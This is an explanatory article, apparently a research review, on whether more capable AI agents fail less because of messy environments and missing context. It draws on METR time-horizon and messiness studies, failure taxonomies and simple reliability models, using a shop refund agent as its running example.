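# Do more capable AI agents fail less from messy environments and missing context?

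## Three ways an AI agent can fail at a task

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops. It calls a tool, such as a search engine, reads the result, picks its next action and repeats the cycle until it finishes or runs out of time or budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, lists research, software engineering and customer service among the jobs developers have built agents for.

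An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, sometimes called a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop of action and observation. The model can act only on what the scaffold passes to it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that leaves a bug in place because some of the terminal's error messages never reach it. The failure would look like the model's fault to anyone who saw only the bug.

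Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and a customer writes to return a $240 coffee machine. The agent looks up the order in a database, opens the shop's policy file, works out the refund, issues the payment and writes a reply. The current policy deducts a 15% restocking fee, so the right refund for most customers is $204.

### A slip, a stale file and an unwritten rule

The agent may have everything it needs and still make a mistake, such as subtracting $15 instead of 15% and paying out $225. The per-step error rate is the chance that an agent gets one step wrong when it has the information it needs and the environment behaves as described.

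The policy file may also be two years old and list an outdated fee of 20%, so the agent does the arithmetic correctly but pays the wrong amount, $192. Or the customer may have bought two machines, but the database reply cuts off after the first, so the agent refunds only one. These failures come from environmental messiness, the features of a task's setting that make it harder than a clean test: faulty tools, stale data, changes during the task, unclear success criteria, and irreversible mistakes.

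Now suppose the customer is a hotel that orders every month, and staff always waive the fee for it. The correct refund is $240, but the agent reads the current policy, calculates correctly and pays $204. This is a failure of missing context, which is information that the task depends on but the agent did not have.

The three mistakes differ in how hard they are to find afterwards. A reviewer can spot the $15 slip from the log of the run alone, but has to compare the stale file with the current policy to catch that mistake, and ask the staff to catch the missed waiver. A program that automatically grades the result would mark $204 as correct if the test's author didn't know about the hotel's arrangement either.

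Ezell and colleagues instead sort the causes of incidents into system factors (training, design, scaffolding), contextual factors and cognitive errors. Both the stale file and the unwritten waiver would count as contextual. In one of their examples, which is close to the refund case, a support agent normally looks up a customer's order history, but request limits sometimes block the lookup, and the agent then offers generic advice. When the subject is model progress, the contextual group is worth splitting in two. A faulty environment often leaves evidence that a better model might notice, such as an old date, a list that stops halfway or an error code, but a fact that nobody supplied may leave none.

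### Where the missing fact is

Missing context varies in how hard it is for the agent to obtain. It might be written somewhere the agent hasn't looked, such as a note about the hotel's waiver in an account folder the agent never opened. It might be known only to someone the agent could ask, such as an account manager who remembers the waiver and can be messaged. Or the agent might be unable to obtain it during the task, for example if a departed colleague made the arrangement by phone and the agent is working at night with no way to reach anyone.

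The first two kinds together make up recoverable context, which the agent could get by searching, testing or asking. Tacit context is unwritten information that only people with experience of the place or project have. The agent can still recover it by asking one of those people, if one is available.

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes the problem at OpenAI, where a small team built a software product of about a million lines of code without writing any of it by hand. The team's agents had no access to knowledge kept in Google Docs, chat threads or people's heads. Lopopolo compares the agent to a new hire who joins three months after a chat discussion settled a design question and doesn't know about it. So the team moved more and more of this knowledge into the code repository, where the agents could read it.

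Some missing context is harder to supply than the rest. In the essay *Where is my ten minute AGI*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examines why a model could not have handled a handful of real emails. For one about a job, the model lacked the recipient's calendar, which is easy to connect. It also didn't know whether the recipient wanted the job. For a follow-up to an earlier conversation, it had no record of what was said. Supplying such records routinely would mean recording people's in-person conversations, which raises problems with privacy and social norms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a business example in its *Economic Index report* (2025). A sales strategy for a key account requires the customer database and also the knowledge in the heads of account executives, marketers and outside contacts.

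Which group a fact belongs to depends as much on the agent's scaffold and permissions as on the fact itself. If the refund agent has a messaging tool, it can ask the manager what he knows. Unwritten habits also show up in records. An agent that pulled up the hotel's last twelve refunds would find that none carried a fee, and a capable model might infer the rule, or at least stop and ask. So a model can sometimes work out a fact it never received. When it has no record or person to consult, it can only guess, though a better model may at least recognize that it is guessing.

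### The edges are blurred

The stale policy file is a case of messiness, but the agent's failure can also be an error of judgement. If the file was dated two years ago and a newer version was in the same folder, a careful employee would have opened the newer one. If the file had no date and there was no newer version, the fault lies almost entirely with whoever maintains the folder. Lopopolo's team had this second problem with its own instructions to agents. One big manual became a "graveyard of stale rules", and the agents could not tell which rules still applied.

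In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) set out to sort real failures by cause. They collected 170 failed runs, identified the first mistake in each run from which the agent never recovered, and gave that mistake one of nine labels. They used a checklist of yes/no questions to decide close cases. One question distinguishes step errors from missing context: "Was all the required information already available at this step?" The table regroups their labels into step errors, environment faults and missing information for three of their settings, with counts calculated from the published percentages. Absent tools and blocked access count as environment faults.

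| Setting | Failed runs | Step errors | Environment | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service, simulated customers | 39 | 23 | 3 | 13 |
| Diagnosing faults in a cloud service | 42 | 28 | 6 | 8 |
| Open-ended web and file tasks | 44 | 31 | 13 | 0 |

Step errors are the most common cause of failure in every setting, but the shares of the other causes vary widely. Missing information caused a third of the failures in the retail tasks, which involve returns and exchanges much like the coffee machine example. It caused none in the web and file tasks, probably because their questions include all the necessary information. The environment caused nearly a third of the failures in those tasks, mostly through blocked pages and safety filters. The retail runs all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so they describe one old model and can't show a trend.

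The 13 retail cases also show how the categories overlap. Barke and colleagues use the label when a required fact was absent and the agent either went ahead without it or failed to ask for it. In at least some of these runs, the agent could have asked, and a better agent might have done so. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, go further and attribute such cases to the model's own shortcomings. They argue that real instructions are usually incomplete, so agents have to fill the gaps from training or by exploring. The same failure can therefore be classified as an under-specified task or as a lack of knowledge in the model, and the choice partly determines whether failures of context appear to persist or vanish.

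Trained people can apply one set of labels consistently. Three annotators who separately labelled 30 of the runs had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Programs are less reliable at this task. The automatic judge that Barke and colleagues built on GPT-5 picked the right label for only 47% of the retail failures. In one cloud case, a query failed because its server was unreachable, but the automatic checks suggested that the query was badly formed. Relying on those checks would have meant labelling an environment fault as an agent error.

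Ezell and colleagues sensibly suggest putting a borderline cause in whichever category best helps to identify the fix. The stale file counts as an error of judgement if a better model would have caught it, and as messiness if only tidying the folder would have helped.

### What "more capable" means

Capability scaling is the improvement of models over successive generations through more compute, better algorithms and more training. Researchers track it by release date, scores on general tests or training compute. These measures are usually correlated, though training compute has become less reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

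Scaffolds improve as models do, so it is hard to credit progress to the models alone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with a standard scaffold, which let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With a scaffold that preserved its internal reasoning between requests, it scored up to 99.9%.

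In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. The results contradicted the preregistered prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, had the widest gap between its best and worst scaffold, at 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs hit by a software defect. With those runs included, the gap is 14 points, and a weaker model has a wider one. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that scaffolds matter for strong models than that strong models depend on them more than weaker models do.

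### Why the distinction matters

Many forecasts of automation start from the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives a model a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The evaluation organisation METR publishes the best-known series. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that a program can check the answers. METR therefore compares a model with an 8-hour horizon to a new hire or freelancer given 8 hours, and warns against assuming that the model can do a day's work of someone who already knows the workplace. Its researchers have rated tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, but an outsider still has to be able to do every task.

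A January 2026 note for METR puts the long-run trend at one doubling of the time horizon every six or seven months, which would bring models to month-long tasks around 2030. It also cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. If failures from messiness and missing context decline at the same rate as ordinary errors, performance on real work will lag the benchmark by a roughly constant amount of time, and the forecast only needs to be shifted later. If they decline more slowly, the lag will grow with each generation, and a forecast based on clean tasks will become less accurate the further ahead it extends.

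A business faces the same issue when it decides whether to wait for a better model or repair its data and documentation now. Lopopolo favors repair, reporting that early progress was slow because the environment was underspecified and that having the agent try harder was almost never the remedy. Anthropic likewise suggests that access to information may limit complex uses more than model ability does. On a budget-approval task tested by Yang and colleagues, a small, cheap model scored 75.0% with a generic scaffold and 98.3% once it had a detailed plan, fewer tools and a check against repeating itself. A frontier model with the generic scaffold scored 97.3%. Across their experiments, the stronger small models gained the most from such changes, so a scaffold does not fully replace ability.

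For the shop, deleting the old policy file takes a minute and helps every current and future model. Writing down each informal arrangement with each client could take months, and might prove unnecessary if next year's agent looks through past refunds and messages the account manager without being told to. But if the arrangement exists only in the memory of someone the agent cannot reach, waiting for a better agent won't help.

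### The question

Even if more capable models fail less often because of messiness and missing context, those failures may not fall as fast as step errors. For example, an older agent might get 40 of every 1,000 refunds wrong: 20 because of step errors, 10 because of messiness and 10 because of missing context. Its successor might get only 17 wrong: 2 because of step errors, 5 because of messiness and 10 because of missing context. Messiness and missing context would then cause 15 failures, down from 20, but those 15 would be most of the 17 that remain, where they used to be half of the total.

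Messiness failures might fall from 10 to 5 because the model learned not to rely on old files, because a new scaffold stopped cutting off database replies, or because someone at the shop cleaned up the folder. Only the first is an effect of the model's capability. Isolating that effect requires a comparison that changes the model but keeps the scaffold and environment the same.

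## What theory predicts when models improve

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the agent gets all n steps right with probability p^n. An agent with 99% accuracy per step finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

The agent has an even chance of finishing a task of n steps when p^n = 0.5, which gives n = ln(0.5) / ln(p). That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. The gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on a test of single steps, but it cuts the error rate to a tenth, so the agent can finish tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

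*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of tasks an agent can complete grows exponentially. Doubling the length from 69 steps requires an accuracy of about 99.5%, doubling it again requires about 99.75%, and each further doubling requires an improvement half the size of the last. The argument assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

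Their experiment tests the first assumption. A model received a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge and the whole plan, so it could fail only by getting a step wrong. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first addition. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even where the smaller ones could already do a single addition.

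Accuracy also fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues suspected that old mistakes were causing new ones, so they planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Under the constant-rate formula, that means about one error in 9,800 additions for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude. So step errors on simple, fully specified work were already rare in 2025. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks have sources of error that this one leaves out.

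### Half-lives

The number of steps in a real task is rarely known. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measures a task by the time a human would need, and proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. This is called a constant hazard rate in survival analysis, the branch of statistics about how long things last. It would give each agent a half-life, as it does for radioactive atoms, and that half-life would equal the agent's 50% time horizon.

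On this theory, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. High reliability is therefore limited to much shorter tasks. The horizon for 80% success is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% success is about a seventieth, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord estimates that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

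Under the half-life theory, a better model has a lower hazard rate, so all its horizons lengthen by the same factor. That would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same pace. The ratio between them fits less well. The theory predicts that the 80% horizon is a third of the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports a quarter to a sixth.

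### The same tasks keep failing

The theory fits less well when an agent attempts the same task several times. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, another third on none, and the rest on some. If all tasks near its time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes carried the same risk, almost all of them would have mixed results. METR normally runs each task six times, and six attempts with even odds all turn out the same only 3% of the time.

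Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. If runs were independent and task length alone determined each system's chance of success, repeated runs of a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, tried a more general formula, which multiplies together the chances of getting each step right, given that the earlier steps went well. The formula accounted for groups of models doing better or worse than expected together, but the same clustering among tasks remained, so something other than length makes certain tasks hard.

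The half-life theory could still hold in a weaker form, in which each task has its own constant failure rate. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same failure rate, its success rate at two hours would be 55% squared, or 30%. The actual figure is 38%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the tasks with the longer half-life. Someone who saw only the averages would think that the agent becomes more reliable the longer it works, although its failure rate within each task never changes.

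Researchers disagree about whether the hazard rate stays constant during a task. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the assumption of a constant rate after a new fit to METR's data suggested that every model's rate falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of constant or even rising rates can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and Zhao finds no evidence of a falling rate in them. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, the results are evidence against a constant or falling rate. However, they depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in the newer dataset the finding disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed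 with real people.

The answer matters most for forecasts of high reliability. The curve Ord now slightly favors implies a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and both curves fit the data about equally well.

Errors within a run are not independent either. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a step off the standard solution path made the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) infers from a steep fall in reliability on long tasks that step errors cluster, and that clustering makes long tasks exponentially harder than p^n implies. The second inference looks wrong, because for a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs free of errors. If ten runs have ten errors between them, all ten fail when each run has one error, but nine succeed when all the errors fall in one run.

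Clustering does harm by making recovery harder. Under p^n, the first error fails the task, so later errors make no difference. Real agents can go back and fix a mistake, unless it leads them into more mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple three-state calculation to show that survival over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors. Better models may therefore gain more on long tasks than their accuracy per step would suggest. There is some sign of this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In its comparison of failed runs, newer models adapted to mistakes more often, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action.

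An agent may fail a task every time because it lacks a skill or because the task omits a fact that retrying won't supply. METR's tasks are self-contained, so GPT-5 probably lacked the skills for the third it did not solve. Repeated failure alone doesn't show which cause is responsible, so someone has to supply the missing fact and run the task again to find out.

### Adding missing context

Suppose a share m of tasks depends on a fact that nobody gave the agent, and the agent manages to obtain the fact with probability r. If it doesn't, the task fails. The overall success rate is then

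S = (1 − m + m r) p^n

The part in brackets is the share of tasks for which the agent ends up with all the facts. It adds the share that never lacked any, 1 − m, to the share for which the agent found what was missing, m r. The formula is an illustration, and the numbers that follow are not based on data. It assumes that missing facts are independent of step errors, so tasks that lack a fact are neither longer nor otherwise harder than the rest, and looking for the fact adds no steps. It also assumes that the agent never guesses a missing fact correctly.

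The table shows success on 100-step tasks when a fifth of them lack a fact (m = 0.2).

| Accuracy per step | Nothing missing | Fact never obtained (r = 0) | Fact obtained half the time (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 29% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 72% | 81% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 79% | 89% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |

If the agent can never obtain the fact, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lifts success from 29% to 72%. Cutting errors tenfold again adds only 7 points, and even an agent that makes no errors succeeds only 80% of the time. An agent that obtains the fact half the time can succeed at most 90% of the time.

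At first the ceiling hardly matters. With 99% accuracy per step, step errors cause most tasks to fail, and an agent that could find half of the missing facts would gain less than 4 points. With 99.9% accuracy, it would gain 9 points. So a company that tested its agents in the early years could reasonably expect missing context to remain a minor issue, but it would matter more as the agents became more accurate.

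A steady trend in 50% horizons could also hide the ceiling. With m = 0.2 and r = 0, the agent's 50% horizon is 47 steps if its per-step accuracy is 99%, and 470 steps if its accuracy is 99.9%. Both horizons are about a third shorter than they would be with nothing missing, but the growth is still tenfold. The ceiling shows up only at a stricter standard such as 90%, where the agent has no horizon because its success rate can't exceed 80%, however short the task.

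But longer tasks probably depend on more facts, which would make m grow with length. Suppose instead that one step in 500, on average, needs a fact that the agent cannot get. As per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time goes from 58 steps to 231 to 330, and even perfect accuracy would raise it only to about 346. With no facts missing, it would go from 69 to 693 to about 6,900. Missing facts would therefore flatten even the 50% trend. Neither effect could appear in METR's trend, because its tasks leave out nothing the agent needs.

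Messiness can enter the formula in two places. A tool that fails at random makes each step more likely to go wrong, which has the same effect as lowering p. A stale policy file is like a missing fact, and r is then the chance that the agent notices the date and finds the current version. METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks is compatible with both.

### Is there a ceiling?

Even a perfect reasoner cannot work out an arbitrary fact that has left no trace. Two online shops could have identical files, messages and past refunds, but in one of them the manager has agreed by phone to waive a hotel's restocking fee. An agent that cannot reach the manager sees the same things in both shops, so it has no basis for acting differently, and whatever it does will be wrong in one of them.

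How many real tasks resemble the phone call is a separate question. Epoch AI argues that work throughout the economy depends on context. One of its examples is an email asking for advice about working in Epoch's field. A model could not answer it well because it lacks information about how Epoch works internally. Epoch notes that a model might answer badly even with all the right information, but says its argument doesn't depend on this. In terms of the formula, Epoch is claiming that m is large, which would hold even if p were 1.

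Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are bad for the first four paragraphs and improve after enough corrections, but they are bad again in the next session because the model retains nothing. Patel considers written instructions a poor substitute for learning, and compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving notes to the next.

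This problem differs from the phone call because the user did tell the model what was wrong, and the model lost that information. Better memory would fix that, and Patel gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as well as a human does. So the argument supports a limit on current designs and a forecast that the limit will eventually lift. In a 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel adds that every company works differently and that a model can discover much of what it needs to know only by working there, so training one model for everybody cannot supply that knowledge in advance.

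The same essay gives the optimists' reply that, although new employees often take six months to become useful, a model could perhaps hold six months of work in its context window, the text it can take in at once. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the more modest claim that newer models already make better use of notes from earlier sessions and will keep improving. Notes also carry risks. Kimi K2.5, for example, tends to bring up whatever is in them even when it is irrelevant.

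A better model can also find the missing fact, for example by looking at the hotel's old refunds or asking the manager. Or it can infer from ordinary business practice that a regular customer might have special terms, and check. Either way, r rises. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that agents improved at using tools and at logical reasoning but still seemed to struggle when they had to seek out relevant information themselves. Those agents are now old, and experiments that withhold a fact can measure how often current ones ask for it.

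Declining to act is harder to fit into the formula. If the agent realizes it doesn't know the hotel's terms and hands the case to the manager, it hasn't completed the task, so S stays the same, but the shop has avoided a wrong payment. If 20 refunds in every 100 depend on unwritten arrangements, an agent that performs every step correctly and hands over exactly those 20 still scores 80%, but it never pays out a wrong amount. A test that records only success and failure doesn't count the wrong payments it avoided.

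Both sides expect p to keep rising. Those who believe in a ceiling think that m is large and that what people write down and whom the agent can reach set a maximum for r. Their opponents think that r is still far below its maximum and will rise with capability, while m shrinks as companies connect more of their records. The two views are partly compatible. If half of the missing facts are recoverable, a better model can raise r from 0 to 0.5 and the ceiling from 80% to 90%, but raising the ceiling further requires somebody to change the records or the permissions.

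Step errors and context failures could still decline at very different rates. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% cuts step errors tenfold. For context failures to fall as fast, the chance of not obtaining a missing fact would also have to fall tenfold, say from 90% to 9%. That is quite possible if nearly all the missing facts are in files the agent can access, but impossible if half of them are out of reach. The phone call argument is sound, but we can't use it to determine which case describes a real workplace.

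### The choice of measure can change the verdict

Researchers who study these failures often compare an agent's success rate on a set of tasks as published (the clean score) with its success rate on the same tasks after a deliberate disturbance, such as a broken tool or a deleted instruction (the perturbed score). Suppose an old model scores 40% clean and 20% perturbed, and its successor scores 80% clean and 60% perturbed.

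| Measure | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the scores | 20 points | 20 points | None |
| Odds ratio | 2.7 | 2.7 | None |
| Relative degradation | 50% | 25% | Down by half |
| Failures on clean tasks | 60% | 20% | Down by two thirds |
| Failures on perturbed tasks | 80% | 40% | Down by half |

Under disturbance, the old model's success rate falls from 40% to 20%, and the new model's falls from 80% to 60%. The odds ratio divides the clean odds (successes divided by failures) by the perturbed odds, and it is about 2.7 for both models. Relative degradation is the share of the clean score lost to the disturbance, which is 50% for the old model and 25% for the new one. A researcher using the odds ratio could report that the new model is no better at coping with disturbance, while one using relative degradation could report that it is twice as good.

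The formula gives a reason to prefer relative degradation for measuring how well an agent obtains missing facts. If the disturbance removes a needed fact from a share m of the tasks, the perturbed score is the clean score multiplied by 1 − m + m r. Relative degradation is then m(1 − r), which doesn't depend on p, whereas the gap and the odds ratio depend on both p and r. In the earlier example with r = 0, the agent's ability to obtain facts doesn't change, and relative degradation stays at 20%. But as per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, the gap widens from 7 points to 18 and the odds ratio rises from 1.4 to 3.6. Someone using either of those measures would think the newer model had become worse at handling missing context.

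Relative degradation shows whether these failures are falling as fast as step errors only when compared with failures on clean tasks. In the table, relative degradation falls by half while failures on clean tasks fall by two thirds, so the new model copes better with the disturbance, but that ability has improved more slowly than its performance on clean tasks.

Even this comparison assumes that the disturbance affects easy and hard tasks equally. If it spoils only hard tasks, which the old model failed anyway, the old model shows no degradation. The new model can do some of the hard tasks when they are clean but fails them when they are disturbed, so its relative degradation is higher, even though it may be no worse than the old model at noticing a broken tool or asking for a missing instruction.

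## Messier benchmark tasks across model generations

Researchers at METR rated the messiness of their existing tasks without altering them, then compared how successive models did on the messier and cleaner ones. The analysis, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, covers models released up to spring 2025 and builds on METR's method for fitting time horizons.

### How METR fits a time horizon

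The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single actions that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 were mostly software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and the other seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering. Skilled people made more than 800 attempts at these tasks, spending 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, although METR's staff had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

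For each agent, METR fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. The fitted parameters are h and β. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

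Predicted success falls gradually as tasks get longer. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, a typical ratio, the curve predicts success on nearly two thirds of half-hour tasks and just over a third of two-hour tasks.

METR then plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

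The only property of a task in this formula is how long it takes a person. If two tasks each take an hour, an agent gets the same predicted score on both, even if one comes with a test the agent can run and the other involves a server that keeps changing. METR looked for the effect of messiness in the difference between predicted and actual scores.

### Sixteen messiness factors

Two contractors and a researcher checked each of the longer tasks for 16 properties, and a task's messiness score is the number it has. The table paraphrases five of the properties.

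| Factor | When a task has it |
|---|---|
| Dynamic environment | The setting changes in ways that matter to success even if the agent does nothing |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker-than-average person from the field would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their best possible score in the first half of the work |
| No means of checking | The task offers no way to check an answer or score along the way |
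| Information seeking | The agent has to gather facts it could not be expected to know, such as how an unfamiliar system behaves |
| Unstated scoring | The instructions leave out part of what counts, and this makes the best course of action uncertain |

The first three factors describe messy environments. The last two are closer to missing context, but that context is recoverable, because METR checked that a person could complete every task from its instructions. Some of the other factors, such as an opponent that exploits weak play, look more like ordinary difficulty. The score therefore broadly measures how awkward a task is and doesn't distinguish faulty environments from missing information.

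The tasks scored an average of 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR's researchers would score "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. For each extra point, agents' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than predicted from the task's length. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not explain.

That slope can't be extended very far. Extending it to the research paper would predict a success rate 47 to 96 percentage points lower than on a task of average messiness. The suite has no tasks in that range of messiness, so we can't tell whether the drop continues or levels off.

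### Parallel improvement

The researchers split the tasks into a less messy and a messier group. On tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau in the messier group. So the gains on tidy tasks carried over to moderately messy ones.

But the gap between messier and less messy tasks did not close, because success rates on both rose by the same number of points. Messier tasks started with more failures, so the same gain removed a smaller share of them.

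A gain of 40 points in 28 months is about 1.4 points a month. At that pace, the 8 points lost to one extra messiness factor equal nearly six months of progress. This rough calculation suggests a lag of months for a slightly messier task. If the lag stays constant, it only delays a forecast.

This result has limitations. Very few tasks under an hour had high messiness scores, so most of the "messier" tasks in that group were only slightly messy. Longer tasks also tended to be messier, so if METR's curve overestimates success on long tasks, some of the effect of length will look like an effect of messiness.

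METR's researchers also chose factors that they expected to cause problems for AI agents, partly from observing the models of the time. They warn that this probably exaggerates the penalty, and that the scores may be less predictive for models released long before or after the analysis. Choosing factors this way could also hide some narrowing of the gap, since a list based on the newest models' weaknesses is biased against those models.

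Several common kinds of mess were almost absent. A program scored every task, no task required cooperation with other agents, and very few penalized a single mistake. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that because of such differences from real work, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin is right that nobody can infer an agent's performance on a 12-point task from this suite. However, the parallel rise is evidence against the view that agents improve only on tidy tasks.

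### Scrambled file names

METR also made one task messier. In the original version, the agent had to use a folder of research papers to answer a question, such as how many tasks the best agent completed "according to the AR report". In the messier version, the folders had random numbers for names, the files had names like "final" or "my_file", and the question no longer named the report.

People took 53 minutes on the scrambled version, up from 24, but the success rate of the model o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file was called the "ARA report", and guessed. The scrambled version didn't name the file, so o1 searched more widely and found it more often.

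The experiment scrambled the names, which slowed people down, but it also removed from the question a slightly wrong name that had been misleading o1. The original version was arguably messier for the model. With only about a hundred runs in total, the 16-point difference could also be chance. Even so, the explanation from the transcripts is plausible, and it shows a weakness in any messiness score that relies on human judgement. METR's usual method would count the scrambled task as more than twice as long and therefore harder.

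### What familiarity with a codebase is worth

In another experiment, METR's researchers measured the value of context more directly. They took five recent issues that no model could have seen in training from one of their own code repositories, and split one issue in two. The repository's maintainers fixed the issues, and outside contractors and three agents tried to. Maintainers graded the results as pull requests, proposed changes that someone reviews before they become part of the code.

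On the four issues with recorded times for both groups, the maintainers took 5, 5, 5 and 20 minutes, while the contractors took 69, 81, 93 and 113 minutes, or roughly 5 to 18 times as long. The 113-minute fix still needed changes before merging.

The agents succeeded about as often as METR's curves predict from the contractors' completion times, and much less often than the curves predict from the maintainers' shorter times. One issue asked for simple comments in ten files. A maintainer could do it in under five minutes, but the agents failed in all of about 30 attempts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all scored zero or close to it on four of the six issues. The two newer models beat GPT-4o only on the other two issues.

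An agent with a two-hour horizon in contractor time would therefore have a horizon of about 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 29 months of progress at seven months per doubling. This lag is much longer than the six months for one messiness factor.

The multiple may be misleading, though, because the contractors lost a similar amount of time on every issue, between 64 and 93 minutes. Learning a codebase could take a roughly fixed amount of time, which would matter less on longer tasks. METR's checks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from open-source projects, are consistent with this. The benchmark's annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting familiar with the code. METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on four issues estimated at under 15 minutes, but their average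 of 132 minutes on two issues estimated at one to four hours was within the estimate.

If missing context adds a fixed amount of time to a task, an agent that can work for the equivalent of several days could spend that time and carry on. The researchers similarly argue that an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up context as new employees do, because new employees often begin to produce value after about a month. But a month-long project probably also depends on more unwritten facts than a five-minute fix, and ten timed issues can't show which effect is larger.

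Some contractors had to look up the tools and statistical methods that the code used. The models already knew these but struggled to understand how the parts of the codebase fit together. Some of the contractors' delay therefore came from a lack of general knowledge, so the 5-to-18-fold difference reflects more than missing context.

### Stronger models fail differently

If step errors fall faster than other failures, the mix of failures should change as models improve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* includes an early comparison. The researchers read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and gave each failure one label.

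| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating a failed action | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

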